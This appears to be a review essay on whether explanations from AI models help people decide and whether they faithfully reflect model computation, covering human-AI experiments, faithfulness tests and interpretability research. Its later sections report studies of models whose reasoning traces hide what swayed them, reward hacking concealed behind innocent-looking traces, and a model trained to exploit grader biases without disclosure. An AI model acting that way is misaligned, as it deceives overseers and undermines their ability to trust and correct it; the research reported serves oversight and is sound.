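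On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the model alone 84%. People who saw the model's prediction and its confidence were right 89% of the time, more often than either alone, and those who also saw the text supporting the prediction were right 88% of the time. Explanations did not significantly improve on showing the confidence in any of the three tasks. Explaining the predicted answer tended to help when the model was right. When the model was wrong, it made people less accurate on the beer reviews and logic questions but more accurate on the book reviews, possibly because most people found the model's mistakes there easy to spot.

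Bansal and colleagues also tried an adaptive explanation, which showed reasons for both answers only when the model's confidence was low. People then agreed with those predictions less often, but when they distrusted a prediction they still had to solve the problem themselves, and their accuracy did not improve significantly.

Written rationales from language models have produced the same pattern. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict whether a student would pass a class or whether an adult earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o. Some also saw a rationale, which the researchers had asked the model to write in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

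People followed the model significantly more often when they saw a neutral rationale than when they saw only the prediction, but none of the three styles of rationale changed their accuracy significantly. An exploratory analysis suggested that this was because people who saw rationales followed both right and wrong predictions more often, with at least as large an increase for the wrong ones. People who read the extremely persuasive rationales did not follow the model any more often than those who read neutral ones, and they took much longer to decide.

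A combined measure can hide this problem. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree (2026)*, an experiment on advice from a model that uses several types of data, measured how often people followed right advice and overrode wrong advice. Explanations raised the combined figure by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The improvement in the combined figure is therefore not evidence that explanations helped people recognise wrong advice.

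Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found a selective effect. They gave 80 university students, in four groups of 20, ten LSAT questions with answers from ChatGPT-5. They chose the questions so that six of the model's answers were right and four were wrong.

| Shown to the student | Chose the model's answer when it was right | Found the right answer when the model was wrong | Overall accuracy |
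|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Prediction and the probability of each answer | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Prediction and an expert's rationale | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Prediction and the model's rationale | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Students who saw the model's rationale accepted more right answers and corrected more wrong ones. They were the only group to beat the model's score of 60%, but they still left more than half of its mistakes uncorrected.

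The benefit did not extend to visual puzzles in which people chose the missing panel. In an experiment with 100 students, accuracy was 24.6% without a model and between 53.5% and 60.5% with each of four kinds of help. Adding a rationale, a heat map or probabilities to the prediction made no significant difference. In a smaller experiment, 27 students answered each puzzle alone, then saw the model's prediction, then an explanation. The prediction raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%, and accuracy was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence on a five-point scale was 3.66 at first and 3.61 after the prediction, and the explanation increased it to 3.81.

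Cohen and colleagues suggest that a written argument suits a verbal question better than a visual puzzle, because the reader doesn't have to translate between words and pictures. The experiments can't establish this, because the rationales for the visual puzzles also came from an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and may have been worse.

### How much could an explanation help?

Experiments like these measure how much an explanation helped but not how much it could have helped. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) uses decision theory to estimate both. It first specifies a decision task, which consists of the possible actions, the possible states of the world, the probability of each state before any evidence, and a score for each combination of action and state.

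In one medical example, a doctor must decide whether to order a biopsy. A biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. Not ordering one scores a fixed amount between 0 and 1, here 0.5. With these scores, a biopsy is the better choice whenever the probability of disease is above 50%.

The value of information is the improvement in the average score that an ideal reasoner could achieve by using it. This reasoner knows exactly how the information is related to the disease and always chooses the action with the highest expected score. In symbols, the value of a piece of information V is

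R(V) − R(∅),

where R(V) is the ideal reasoner's average score with V and R(∅) is the best average score without any information about the individual case.

Suppose 40 of 100 patients have the disease. Ordering biopsies for everyone would score 0.4 on average, and ordering none would score 0.5, so R(∅) is 0.5. A scan divides the patients into 30 at high risk, of whom 24 have the disease, and 70 at low risk, of whom 16 do. The ideal reasoner orders biopsies only for the high-risk group and scores (24 + 70 × 0.5) / 100 = 0.59, so the scan is worth 0.09. Another scan might divide the patients into groups with risks of 35% and 45%. It provides some information about the disease, but its value for this decision is zero because neither group's risk is above 50%.

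Guo and colleagues define three values for an explanation. One of these, the theoretical value, is the gain from making perfect use of everything the person could see about the case. It sets the same upper limit for every explanation. If it is small, there is little point in designing an explanation for that decision.

The human-complementary value accounts for what people already do well. The researchers collect the decisions people make without the explanation and give them to the ideal reasoner as evidence. The value is how much more the reasoner would gain from the full details of each case. If doctors already order biopsies for the right patients, this value is close to zero.

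The behavioural value is the explanation's usefulness, measured as the change in people's average score. It can exceed the theoretical value only if people were scoring worse without the explanation than they would have by always taking the same action. Guo and colleagues regard this as a sign of a badly designed task, because just telling people how common each state is would have helped.

### Why an ideal reasoner gains nothing from an explanation

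An explanation that a fixed procedure computes from the model's inputs and prediction can't help an ideal reasoner who already has both. Let x be the inputs, ŷ the prediction, z the explanation and s the true state. Since x and ŷ completely determine z, the reasoner can work out z before seeing it. Seeing it changes nothing, so

p(s | x, ŷ, z) = p(s | x, ŷ).

The reasoner's probabilities don't change, so the best action and its expected score don't either. Guo and colleagues prove this with a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell on when one source of information is at least as good as another for every decision. By the same argument, the reasoner also gains nothing from the prediction if the model uses only inputs that the reasoner has.

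An explanation can help people even when it only states what follows from information they already have, because that may be hard for them to work out. Suppose a model is asked whether 8,051 is a prime number, answers "no" and gives the explanation 83 × 97 = 8,051. An ideal reasoner learns nothing from this, because the factors follow from the number itself. Most people couldn't find the factors quickly, but they can do the multiplication and see that the model is right.

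Guo and colleagues describe two kinds of limited reasoner whom an explanation can help. The first takes in the evidence imperfectly, like a doctor who skims a long record and misses an important line. Feature attribution may direct the doctor to that line with less effort than rereading the record would take. The second has the right beliefs but doesn't reliably choose the best action, perhaps for lack of time. An explanation may help this person judge how likely the prediction is to be right, and so how much weight to give it. For example, the person can simply check whether the highlighted inputs are ones they would have considered important.

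An explanation that highlights inputs helps only people who have some knowledge of the subject. If a model predicts a disease, someone who knows nothing about how the inputs relate to the disease, or how often the model is right, can't judge whether the highlighted inputs make sense. An explanation helps that person only if it includes direct information about the answer, such as the probability that the prediction is correct.

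People may also have seen less of the input than the model has. No doctor reads every input to the mortality model of Avati and colleagues, so a doctor may first learn of a patient's old diagnosis from an attribution. The proof doesn't rule out a gain in this case, because it assumes a reasoner who already has every input.

### Estimates of the possible and actual gain

Guo and colleagues applied the biopsy scores to chest X-rays and hospital records. The theoretical value was about 0.12, or roughly 25% of the score possible without information about the individual patient. To calculate it, they had to group similar cases, because each X-ray occurs only once in the data. Without grouping, the ideal reasoner could have looked up every answer and appeared perfect.

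The study then compared four kinds of explanation for a model that read the X-rays: two feature attribution methods, the most similar patient with the same prediction, and the most similar patient with a different prediction. By themselves, the similar patients were more informative about the disease than the attributions. All four were much less valuable than the full details of the case, so a doctor would still have to get most of the useful information from the X-ray itself.

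The human-complementary value was also about 0.12, so the recorded decisions contained almost none of the information needed for a better score. But the researchers simulated these decisions by applying rules to findings in radiologists' reports, rather than using doctors' actual choices about whether to order a biopsy. They also inferred the disease, a heart condition, from blood tests. The result may therefore reflect poor rules more than poor judgement by radiologists. The scores are also artificial, since they give missing a disease no more weight than sparing a healthy patient a biopsy. The example shows how to do the calculation, but a hospital shouldn't take 0.12 as an estimate of what explanations could add to its own decisions.

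A reanalysis of two earlier experiments used decisions people had actually made. In the experiment on fake hotel reviews, people's decisions without explanations captured only about a fifth of the available information. Heat maps on the text raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, similar examples by 8, and heat maps that highlighted random words by 7. The uncertainty ranges of all three overlap, so much of the benefit may have had little to do with which words the heat map highlighted, as with the placebo explanations in the meal-planning app.

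In the other experiment, by Bansal and colleagues on beer and book reviews, explanations changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 percentage points. Guo and colleagues found that the explanations contained almost no useful information that people's decisions had not already captured. They conclude that this analysis would have predicted the disappointing result, and they recommend a pilot study without explanations so that designers can look for explanations that supply the information people are missing. Two experiments whose results were already known are only weak evidence that such forecasts will succeed.

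Guo and colleagues also applied the method to an explanation of a model's internals. They trained one language model on toxic comments and another on non-toxic ones. The task was to read an input and one model's output, and judge whether that model had been trained on toxic comments. The explanation described the model's most important internal features, which the researchers extracted with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to separate a model's internal activity into simpler parts.

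For an ideal reasoner, the explanation became more valuable as it listed more features, up to three, which supplied about 96% of the available value. Another language model, Qwen3-14B, made the judgements in place of people. Its accuracy improved by 2 percentage points with three features and by 4 with five. The explanation therefore contained far more useful information than Qwen used, but the demonstration doesn't show how much a person would have used.

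### Average effects across experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation and corrected for small samples. People working with a model did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07).

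Vaccaro and colleagues found that the effect of combining a person with a model depended strongly on which was better alone. When the person was better, the combination outperformed both (g = 0.46), but when the model was better, the combination did worse than the model alone (g = −0.54). One group of researchers obtained both results with the same design. With help from a model that was 73% accurate, people identifying birds improved from 81% to 90% accuracy. People detecting fake hotel reviews, also helped by a model that was 73% accurate, improved from 55% to 69%, which was still below the model's own accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the model. As models improve, more tasks will resemble the hotel reviews, where people reduce accuracy by overruling a model that is better than they are.

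Vaccaro and colleagues compared experiments with and without explanations and found no significant difference in how well people and models performed together relative to the better of the two alone. They conclude that researchers might spend less effort on explanations and more on dividing tasks between people and models. However, this comparison doesn't measure the usefulness of explanations directly, because the experiments that included them may also have used harder tasks or better models.

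*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled experiments that compared people who saw only predictions with people who also saw explanations. The comparisons covered 7,706 people and tasks in which each answer was either right or wrong. Explanations improved performance by 0.09 standard deviations (95% interval 0.01 to 0.16). If people's scores had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, that would be a gain of less than one point. If we picked one person at random from each group, the person who saw explanations would do better only about 53% of the time.

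Haag rated each experiment for its risk of bias, considering, for example, whether the researchers had assigned people to groups at random and whether they might have reported only some of their results.

| Comparison | Effect in standard deviations | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation and prediction against no help | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Explanation and prediction against prediction alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
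| The same, low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| The same, some concerns | 0.11 | −0.04 to 0.25 |
| The same, high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |

In the most reliable experiments, the benefit was too small to distinguish from zero. The much larger effect in the first row includes the benefit of the prediction.

Choosing a different type of explanation doesn't seem to solve the problem. The effect was 0.11 for feature attribution, 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for counterfactual explanations, and these differences were not significant. In some experiments, people who received no explanation saw the model's confidence as well as its prediction, which left less for an explanation to add.

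Explanations can help on some tasks and harm on others even when their average effect is close to zero. When Haag removed five unusual results, most of the variation between experiments disappeared and the average remained about 0.10. Large benefits therefore seem rare in the experiments so far, although experiments with recent language models are too new to have much influence on these averages.

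### Learning from outcomes

People may need practice to learn what an explanation implies about a prediction. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that most experiments give participants no chance to practice. They reexamined the 74 papers that Vaccaro and colleagues had analyzed. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases without practice, and participants never learned which answers were right. Only 10 of the papers included outcome feedback, which shows participants the correct answer as they go along.

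When people saw explanations but got no outcome feedback, they did worse with the model than the better of the person or the model working alone (g = −0.31, 95% interval −0.48 to −0.11). When they got both, the estimate was positive but uncertain (g = 0.3, interval −0.18 to 0.48). Berger and colleagues estimated a 97% probability that feedback was associated with better results in experiments with explanations. They found no clear difference in experiments without explanations. This fits the idea that people use feedback to learn which explanations accompany good predictions.

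The comparison is correlational, as Berger and colleagues acknowledge, because no experiment in the collection gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others. Experiments with feedback may have differed in other ways that made synergy easier to achieve. When the researchers added other features of the experiments to the analysis, the direction of the result stayed the same. But the estimate for explanations with feedback rests on only 24 results from four papers.

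The paper by Bansal and colleagues, one of the four, shows how the positive figure could mislead. Participants got feedback on every answer, and together with the AI they did better than either people or the AI alone, but so did those who saw no explanations. Synergy in an experiment with explanations therefore doesn't prove that the explanations caused it. Participants in the study by Marusich and colleagues also got feedback after every decision, and explanations still didn't make them more accurate. However, each person made only 20 decisions after practice, which may have been too few to learn from. An experiment that varied both explanations and feedback over many cases would be more informative than another comparison of past studies.

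Feedback in medicine is often slow and incomplete. A doctor who receives an alert that a patient will die within a day soon learns whether it was right. A doctor who orders a biopsy also learns the result, but if they decide against one, they may not find out for years whether the patient had the disease. Their feedback therefore comes mostly from the cases where they acted. Berger and colleagues accept that noisy or delayed feedback makes learning harder.

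### Checking the answer

Fok and Weld propose that an explanation improves decisions to the extent that it lets people verify the answer. Their main example is deciding whether a maze has a path from its entrance to its exit. If a model only answers "yes", people must either trust it or search the maze themselves. If it also draws the path, they can check whether the path crosses a wall. As with factoring 8,051, finding the answer is slow but checking it is quick.

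Someone who can check a model's answers can benefit even from a poor model. Fok and Weld imagine a person who classifies 80% of images correctly and a model that classifies only 10% correctly. If the explanations let the person recognise every correct prediction, they can accept those and classify the rest themselves, for an expected accuracy of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%. If the explanations merely persuaded them to accept every prediction, their accuracy would fall to 10%.

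The same form of explanation may let a reader check a model's answer in one task but not in another. Suppose a model is asked where Albert Einstein was born and highlights a sentence in a reliable encyclopedia that names Ulm. The reader can check the answer by reading that sentence. If the model instead judges a film review to be positive and highlights a sentence of praise, the reader still doesn't know whether the rest of the review is negative, so the highlight could make a wrong answer seem plausible.

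Verification is also a matter of degree. A drawing of 90% of the path through a maze would still save most of the work. In other cases the check works in only one direction, since a path that crosses a wall doesn't prove that there is no other path. A path to one exit doesn't show which of three exits is closest, but the shortest paths to all three would.

Fok and Weld reviewed 29 tasks from published studies and judged that the explanations let people verify the model's predictions in five. In all five, the person and model together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24, they did not. In the remaining three they did, but they also did when people saw the model's predictions and confidence without explanations. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed verification, after the studies' results were available. Independent judges who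 didn't know the results would provide a stronger test.

The LSAT results partly fit their theory. Students can check an argument about a passage against the passage itself, and ChatGPT-5's rationales helped them accept right answers and correct wrong ones. But Fok and Weld had classified the expert rationales that Bansal and colleagues used for LSAT questions as not allowing verification. When Cohen and colleagues reused those rationales, students did much worse with them than with ChatGPT-5's. Whether people can verify an answer may therefore depend on how well the explanation is written as well as on the kind of task.

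Guo and colleagues dispute the claim that an explanation must allow verification to improve a decision. They argue that it can help by changing how much weight people give to their own knowledge. A note that a model performs poorly on scans from older machines doesn't verify any diagnosis, but it gives a radiologist good reason to rely more on their own reading. The disagreement depends partly on what counts as verification. If it means a nearly conclusive check, Guo and colleagues are right that other information can be useful. If it includes any evidence about whether a prediction is right, the two views are close, but the claim that explanations must allow verification then predicts much less.

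Fok and Weld accept that an explanation may reveal an obvious fault even if it can't confirm an answer. If a model diagnoses lung cancer and highlights a mark outside the lung, the doctor has reason to ignore the diagnosis. They think this rarely improves decisions, since models often give plausible reasons for wrong answers. The doctor may also reject a correct diagnosis because the model gave a bad reason for it. Even a doctor who is right to reject the model's diagnosis then has to make one without help, so the explanation has saved no time.

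Many medical predictions can't be verified at the time the doctor has to act. A list of influential inputs can't establish that a patient will die within a day, because the outcome also depends on events that haven't happened yet. A claim about something already visible is easier to check. If a model reports a fracture and marks its position on an X-ray, a radiologist can look at that spot again. As with the maze, the check is one-sided, because a mark can't rule out a fracture elsewhere. Most participants in these experiments were crowd workers or students, so trials with physicians may give different results.

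People may not make the effort to check an explanation, even when they can. Some designs make users think about the case first, which can increase their attention but takes more time. Fok and Weld expect such designs to work better with explanations that are quick to check.

Fok and Weld consider faithfulness less important than verifiability for a single decision. A model might correctly classify 8,051 as composite without factoring it, while a separate program finds the factors, 83 and 97, and presents them as the explanation. This would misdescribe how the model reached its answer, but anyone who multiplied the factors could still rely on the answer. They would learn nothing about whether the model will classify the next number correctly.

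## Do explanations show how the model works?

To learn how a model reached an answer, a person has to study its computation, and there are several things to know about it.

Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* distinguishes three kinds of transparency. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the rules by which a program turns inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out those rules. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened when the program was run on one occasion, with particular data on a particular machine.

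People can understand a program's algorithm, its code or a particular run without understanding the other two. Cosmologists knew what two standard software packages were supposed to calculate, but they discovered errors in the code only when they compared the packages' results. In telescopes that hang from balloons, cosmic rays can flip bits in the stored data, and people couldn't detect this from the algorithm or the code. A mortality alert might go off because a laboratory sent one patient's lactate in the wrong units. The model's rules and code would be unchanged, so people could find the mistake only from a record of that run.

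An engineer can read every weight in a deep neural network and trace every calculation, and still not know what rule the network has learned. Knowing the training procedure doesn't reveal the rule either, because the algorithm that adjusts the weights is different from the one the trained network runs.

Creel uses LIME, a feature attribution method, to show what an explanation of a single prediction can supply. LIME fits a simple linear model to the black box's outputs for inputs close to the one being explained. For a diagnosis of flu, it might list sneezing, headache and the absence of fatigue. Creel counts this as a limited form of functional transparency, since it describes the part of the model's rule that applied to this patient. It doesn't supply structural or run transparency, because the black box never builds a linear model or a list of symptoms.

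*The Allure of Simplicity* (Grote, 2023) applies Creel's terms to medicine but defines run opacity differently, as not knowing how a model arrived at a single output. By that definition, LIME would reduce run opacity. On either definition, the list covers only cases close to this one. Suppose a model assigns a higher risk the further a patient's temperature is from 37°C. For a patient at 39°C, a local explanation correctly reports that a higher temperature would raise the risk. For a patient at 35°C, a higher temperature would lower it. Someone who had read only the first explanation would wrongly predict the model's output for the second patient.

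### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) set four conditions for a faithful explanation in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*. Replacing any step with its opposite must change the answer. The answer must depend on the stated reasons and not on something else. The explanation must include every critical cause, though not every calculation. The reasoning must be sound. Barez and colleagues call the four conditions jointly necessary, but concede that soundness isn't strictly required because a model can reason badly. The concession seems right, since a faithful explanation of a model that follows a foolish rule has to report that rule.

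A common test of feature attribution is to delete the inputs with the highest scores and see whether the prediction changes. Afroogh and colleagues describe a neuroradiology study that used this test on a language model that assigned scanning protocols. Deleting the words with the highest attributions made the model much less accurate, so the attributions passed the test. But expert reviewers found that the highlighted words were often generic and that clinically decisive ones were missing. The attributions may have been wrong, or the model may have relied on generic words and the attributions correctly showed this. Afroogh and colleagues point out that nobody could tell which, because the deletion test might itself have missed inputs that mattered.

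An explanation of a model should change when the model changes. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this on heat maps for image classifiers. In one experiment they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, which destroyed what it had learned, and compared the heat maps before and after. In another they trained a network on images with shuffled labels, so that the labels were unrelated to the pictures. Some methods, notably Guided BackProp, produced similar maps despite these changes. A doctor who saw such a map outline a tumour would learn something about the picture but very little about the model.

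Afroogh and colleagues infer that explanation methods give the same explanation whatever the model is. The experiments support this only for the methods that failed. The simplest method, which measures how strongly the output responds to each pixel, passed. However, passing is weak evidence that a method shows how the model works, because a map can change with the weights and still highlight the wrong places.

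In 2022 Adebayo and other colleagues tested whether explanations could reveal a false cue that the user doesn't already suspect. They planted cues such as a tag or a blurred background in the training images, and confirmed that the trained models relied on them. The explanations did little to help someone who didn't know which cue to look for. They helped least with cues like the blur, which isn't an object that a viewer would notice in a heat map. Some attributions also pointed to a planted cue when the model did not rely on it. The heat map that highlighted a hospital's name was an easier case, because a viewer can easily recognise that the name isn't part of a tumour.

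Researchers still have no agreed test of whether an explanation shows how a model works. In *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024, revised April 2026), Haufe, Wilming and colleagues complain that developers often define a method by its algorithm and never say what a correct result would be. LIME's creators, for example, did not specify which features it should highlight. Haufe and colleagues recommend testing methods on artificial data built with a known right answer, but they report that such tests are not yet standard.

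### A faithful explanation that misleads

Even a perfectly faithful attribution can mislead a reader about the world. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) gives a small example. A model has to recover a signal z from two measurements,

x₁ = z + η and x₂ = η,

where η is noise that has nothing to do with z. The best model is x₁ − x₂, because z + η − η = z. If the signal and the noise can each be 1 or −1, there are four equally likely cases.

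| Signal z | Noise η | x₁ | x₂ | x₁ − x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 |

Knowing only x₂ doesn't help predict the signal, because each value of x₂ occurs once with a signal of 1 and once with −1. x₁ alone determines the signal in two cases, but in the other two x₁ is 0 and the signal could be either 1 or −1. With both measurements, the model is right every time. Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor variable because it doesn't predict the target on its own but improves the prediction by removing noise from another measurement.

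The model gives x₂ a weight of −1, equal in size to the weight of x₁ but opposite in sign. An attribution with this weight describes the model correctly, but a reader may wrongly conclude that x₂ is related to the signal.

Haufe and colleagues give a medical example. Suppose a disease depends on how far a patient's blood pressure is above normal for their age, and not on age itself. The average patient has a pressure of 135, where 125 is normal for their age, so the excess is 10. An older patient has a pressure of 155, where 145 is normal, so the excess is again 10 and the model assigns average risk. Compared with the average patient, this patient's pressure contributes +20 to the predicted risk and their age contributes −20. A doctor who reads that age lowered the patient's risk by 20 points may think that old age protects against the disease.

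Many popular methods, including LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations, give importance to suppressor variables. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) concluded from a benchmark that many of them perform poorly for this reason. The benchmark counted a feature as important only if it was statistically related to the target. That standard suits someone looking for the causes of a disease, but not an engineer. If the instrument that measures the suppressor x₂ breaks, the model will start making mistakes, and an engineer relying on an attribution that ignored x₂ would have had no warning.

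It is not even clear whether a model such as x₁ − x₂ "uses" x₂. Editing x₂ in the data while leaving x₁ alone changes the output, but if the noise itself changes in the world, x₁ and x₂ rise or fall together and the output stays the same. Haufe and colleagues therefore warn against inferring that a model discriminates from an attribution that ranks sex or race highly, since the model may be removing variation related to that attribute from other inputs. An auditor would have to examine how the inputs are related in the data, because the weights alone don't show which is happening. Even with a model this simple, a person who understands it completely could still draw the wrong conclusion about x₂.

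### Do written rationales match the computation?

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, can affect the answer that follows it because the model's earlier text becomes part of its input, but a rationale written after the answer can't have affected that answer.

People often treat reasoning traces as explanations. Barez and colleagues collected 1,000 papers about these traces from April 2024 to June 2025 and had GPT-4o classify what each one assumed. In 21.7% of the papers, a central method or safety argument depended on the trace being a true account of the model's computation. Of the 35 papers on medical AI, which the researchers also checked by hand, 14 depended on this assumption.

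Researchers usually test a reasoning trace by adding a hint to the prompt and checking whether the trace includes it. In an early version of this test, Turpin and colleagues (2023) reordered the options in the example questions of multiple-choice prompts so that the right answer was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position on new questions where it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The written reasoning never mentioned the position and instead justified whichever answer the model had chosen.

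Those models had no special training in reasoning. In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used six kinds of hint to test two models that had such training. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Reasoning traces that omitted the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it. In a related experiment, a model that learned in training to exploit hints for reward mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

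In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the hint test on 12 open-weight models. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six hints that pointed to a wrong answer. A hint counted as influential if the model switched to the hinted answer, which happened 10,276 times.

Young measured acknowledgement in two ways. The first procedure searched each trace for words connected with the hint, counted any match as an acknowledgement, and had three language models judge the rest. In the second, Claude Sonnet 4 read every trace and judged whether it showed that the answer depended on the hint. Overall, the first procedure found acknowledgements in 82.6% of cases and the second in 69.7%.

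| Hint | Word search, then three judges | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| A data tag lists this answer | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer without permission | 88.4% | 79.4% |

The row for the professor shows how much the result depends on the definition of acknowledgement. A trace can pass a word search by mentioning the professor's opinion, then give an independent argument for the same answer without revealing that the opinion determined it. Young found a rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, nearly twice what Chen and colleagues had reported, and attributes the difference partly to more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement. Faithfulness also ranged from 39.7% to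 89.9% across models, and model size was a poor predictor of it.

The results are worse for someone who reads only the final answer. By a rough keyword count, the models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of traces and in no final answers. Young calls this suppression, but final answers are usually much shorter than traces and leave most things out. Whatever the reason for the omission, a clinician who sees only the final answer would not learn what had swayed the decision.

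A hint test covers only one possible influence. A model's trace might mention the hint and still give a false account of the rest of its reasoning. Other researchers therefore remove or alter individual steps in a trace and check whether the answer changes. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) did this for 16 models. In most general-purpose models, fewer than 18% of the steps were necessary for the answer. In OpenAI's o4-mini, which was trained with reinforcement learning to reason, between 74% and 88% were necessary on five of six tasks, but 24% were on the sixth, a set of medical exam questions. The trace was least informative on the task closest to clinical use, perhaps because the model could recall medical facts without working them out.

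This test can miss a step that contributed to the answer, because a model with several routes to an answer may still reach it when one is blocked. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that still outputs 12 as the square root of 144 after someone deletes the step "144 = 12 × 12". The step may have contributed to the original answer, with another route producing the same answer after the deletion. Deleting text can also produce a trace that the model would never write, and the model's answer may change for that reason alone.

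Traces seem to be most faithful when a model can't solve the problem without them. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two studies that found this, along with another in which models kept writing long after they had settled on an answer. If a hard problem needs ten intermediate results and the model can't hold them all internally, it has to write some of them down. An overseer can then catch misbehaviour by reading the trace, even if it omits much of the computation. However, in an experiment by Baker and colleagues (2025), training that penalised a model for suspicious reasoning taught it to misbehave while writing innocent-looking traces. Traces are therefore better evidence when the model hasn't been trained to make them look good.

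### Looking inside the model

In the tests described so far, researchers infer what a model computes from how its output changes. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability examine the model's internal activity directly. They look for features, which are patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable ideas, and for circuits, which are the connections through which features affect one another and the output.

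In 2025, researchers at Anthropic used such methods to study how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They reported on the research site Transformer Circuits Thread that the model uses two paths at once. On one path, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92. On the other, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 lead to a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, the two paths give 95.

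The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. Children learn this method at school, but the researchers found the same two paths as before and no sign of carrying. They suggest that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's explanations, but learned to do arithmetic by a separate process that produced no such explanation. The model's explanation is a valid way to check that the sum is 95, but a false account of how the model computed it.

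The two paths do not fully explain how models add. In a later account by Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of models, numbers correspond to positions on a set of circles. On a circle with ten positions, moving 9 places on from position 6 leads to position 5, which gives the last digit of the sum. A circle with two positions separates odd numbers from even ones, which helps to tell 17 from 16 and 18. This account is compatible with a feature for sums that end in 5, because it describes how the network might compute what that feature represents. A person can therefore know a model's method at one level of detail without knowing it at a finer level.

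Studying a model's internals can also distinguish faithful written reasoning from invented reasoning. When Claude 3.5 Haiku had to find the square root of 0.64, the researchers saw it compute the square root of 64, as its text said. When it had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and the user suggested that the answer was 4, the model wrote 0.8 for the cosine, which it had obtained internally by dividing 4 by 5. The researchers confirmed this by suppressing the features for 4 and for division by 5, which moved the model away from 0.8. When they changed the suggested answer, the written calculation changed to match it.

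In one medical example, the researchers described a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant, with high blood pressure, a headache and pain under the right ribs, and asked the model which other symptom to check for. It suggested disturbed vision. The question didn't mention preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, but the model's features for it were active. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model instead suggested loss of appetite, a symptom of gallbladder disease, which was also among the model's candidate diagnoses. For a doctor, this evidence is closer to the model's real reason than a rationale written afterwards. But the case came from a textbook, and the researchers warn that it doesn't show that anyone should trust a model's medical answers without an expert.

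Explanations appeal to auditors mainly because they might reveal something that a model's text conceals. The same researchers examined a model that colleagues had trained to exploit the biases of an automatic grader without disclosing it. They found a feature for those biases that was active in all 100 test conversations, but in only one of 100 texts with the same content and no conversational format. One bias was the grader's supposed preference for poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. Suppressing the features related to the biases cut the probability that the model would begin such a verse from about 48% to 12%. The researchers had an advantage because they knew that somebody had planted a goal.

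Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even for short prompts, and that a person needs several hours to understand the result for a prompt of a few dozen words. Some of what the method finds may come from the tools rather than the model. It also couldn't show why the model paid attention to the user's suggested answer.

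*Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) tries a less demanding approach than mapping the whole circuit. It aims to recognise unfaithful reasoning from how a model's internal states change as the trace proceeds. A detector like this could warn users that a trace is suspect, but it wouldn't show what the model had done instead.

### Full understanding or useful results?

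These difficulties have divided researchers over what the field should aim for. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. It now chooses concrete problems, such as detecting when a model misbehaves, and judges a method by whether it solves them better than simpler methods. The team had reason to be cautious, because earlier that year it had found that detectors built on features from sparse autoencoders were worse at spotting unfamiliar kinds of harmful requests than a basic classifier trained directly on the model's activity.

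Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, replied within days that full understanding was still worth pursuing and that the field was making progress towards it. Gao and colleagues had trained language models in which most of the weights are zero, so that each part connects to only a few others. The circuits in these models are much smaller and easier to trace. Barez and colleagues note that such a model would have to be far larger than an ordinary one to match its abilities, and that this isn't practical at present.

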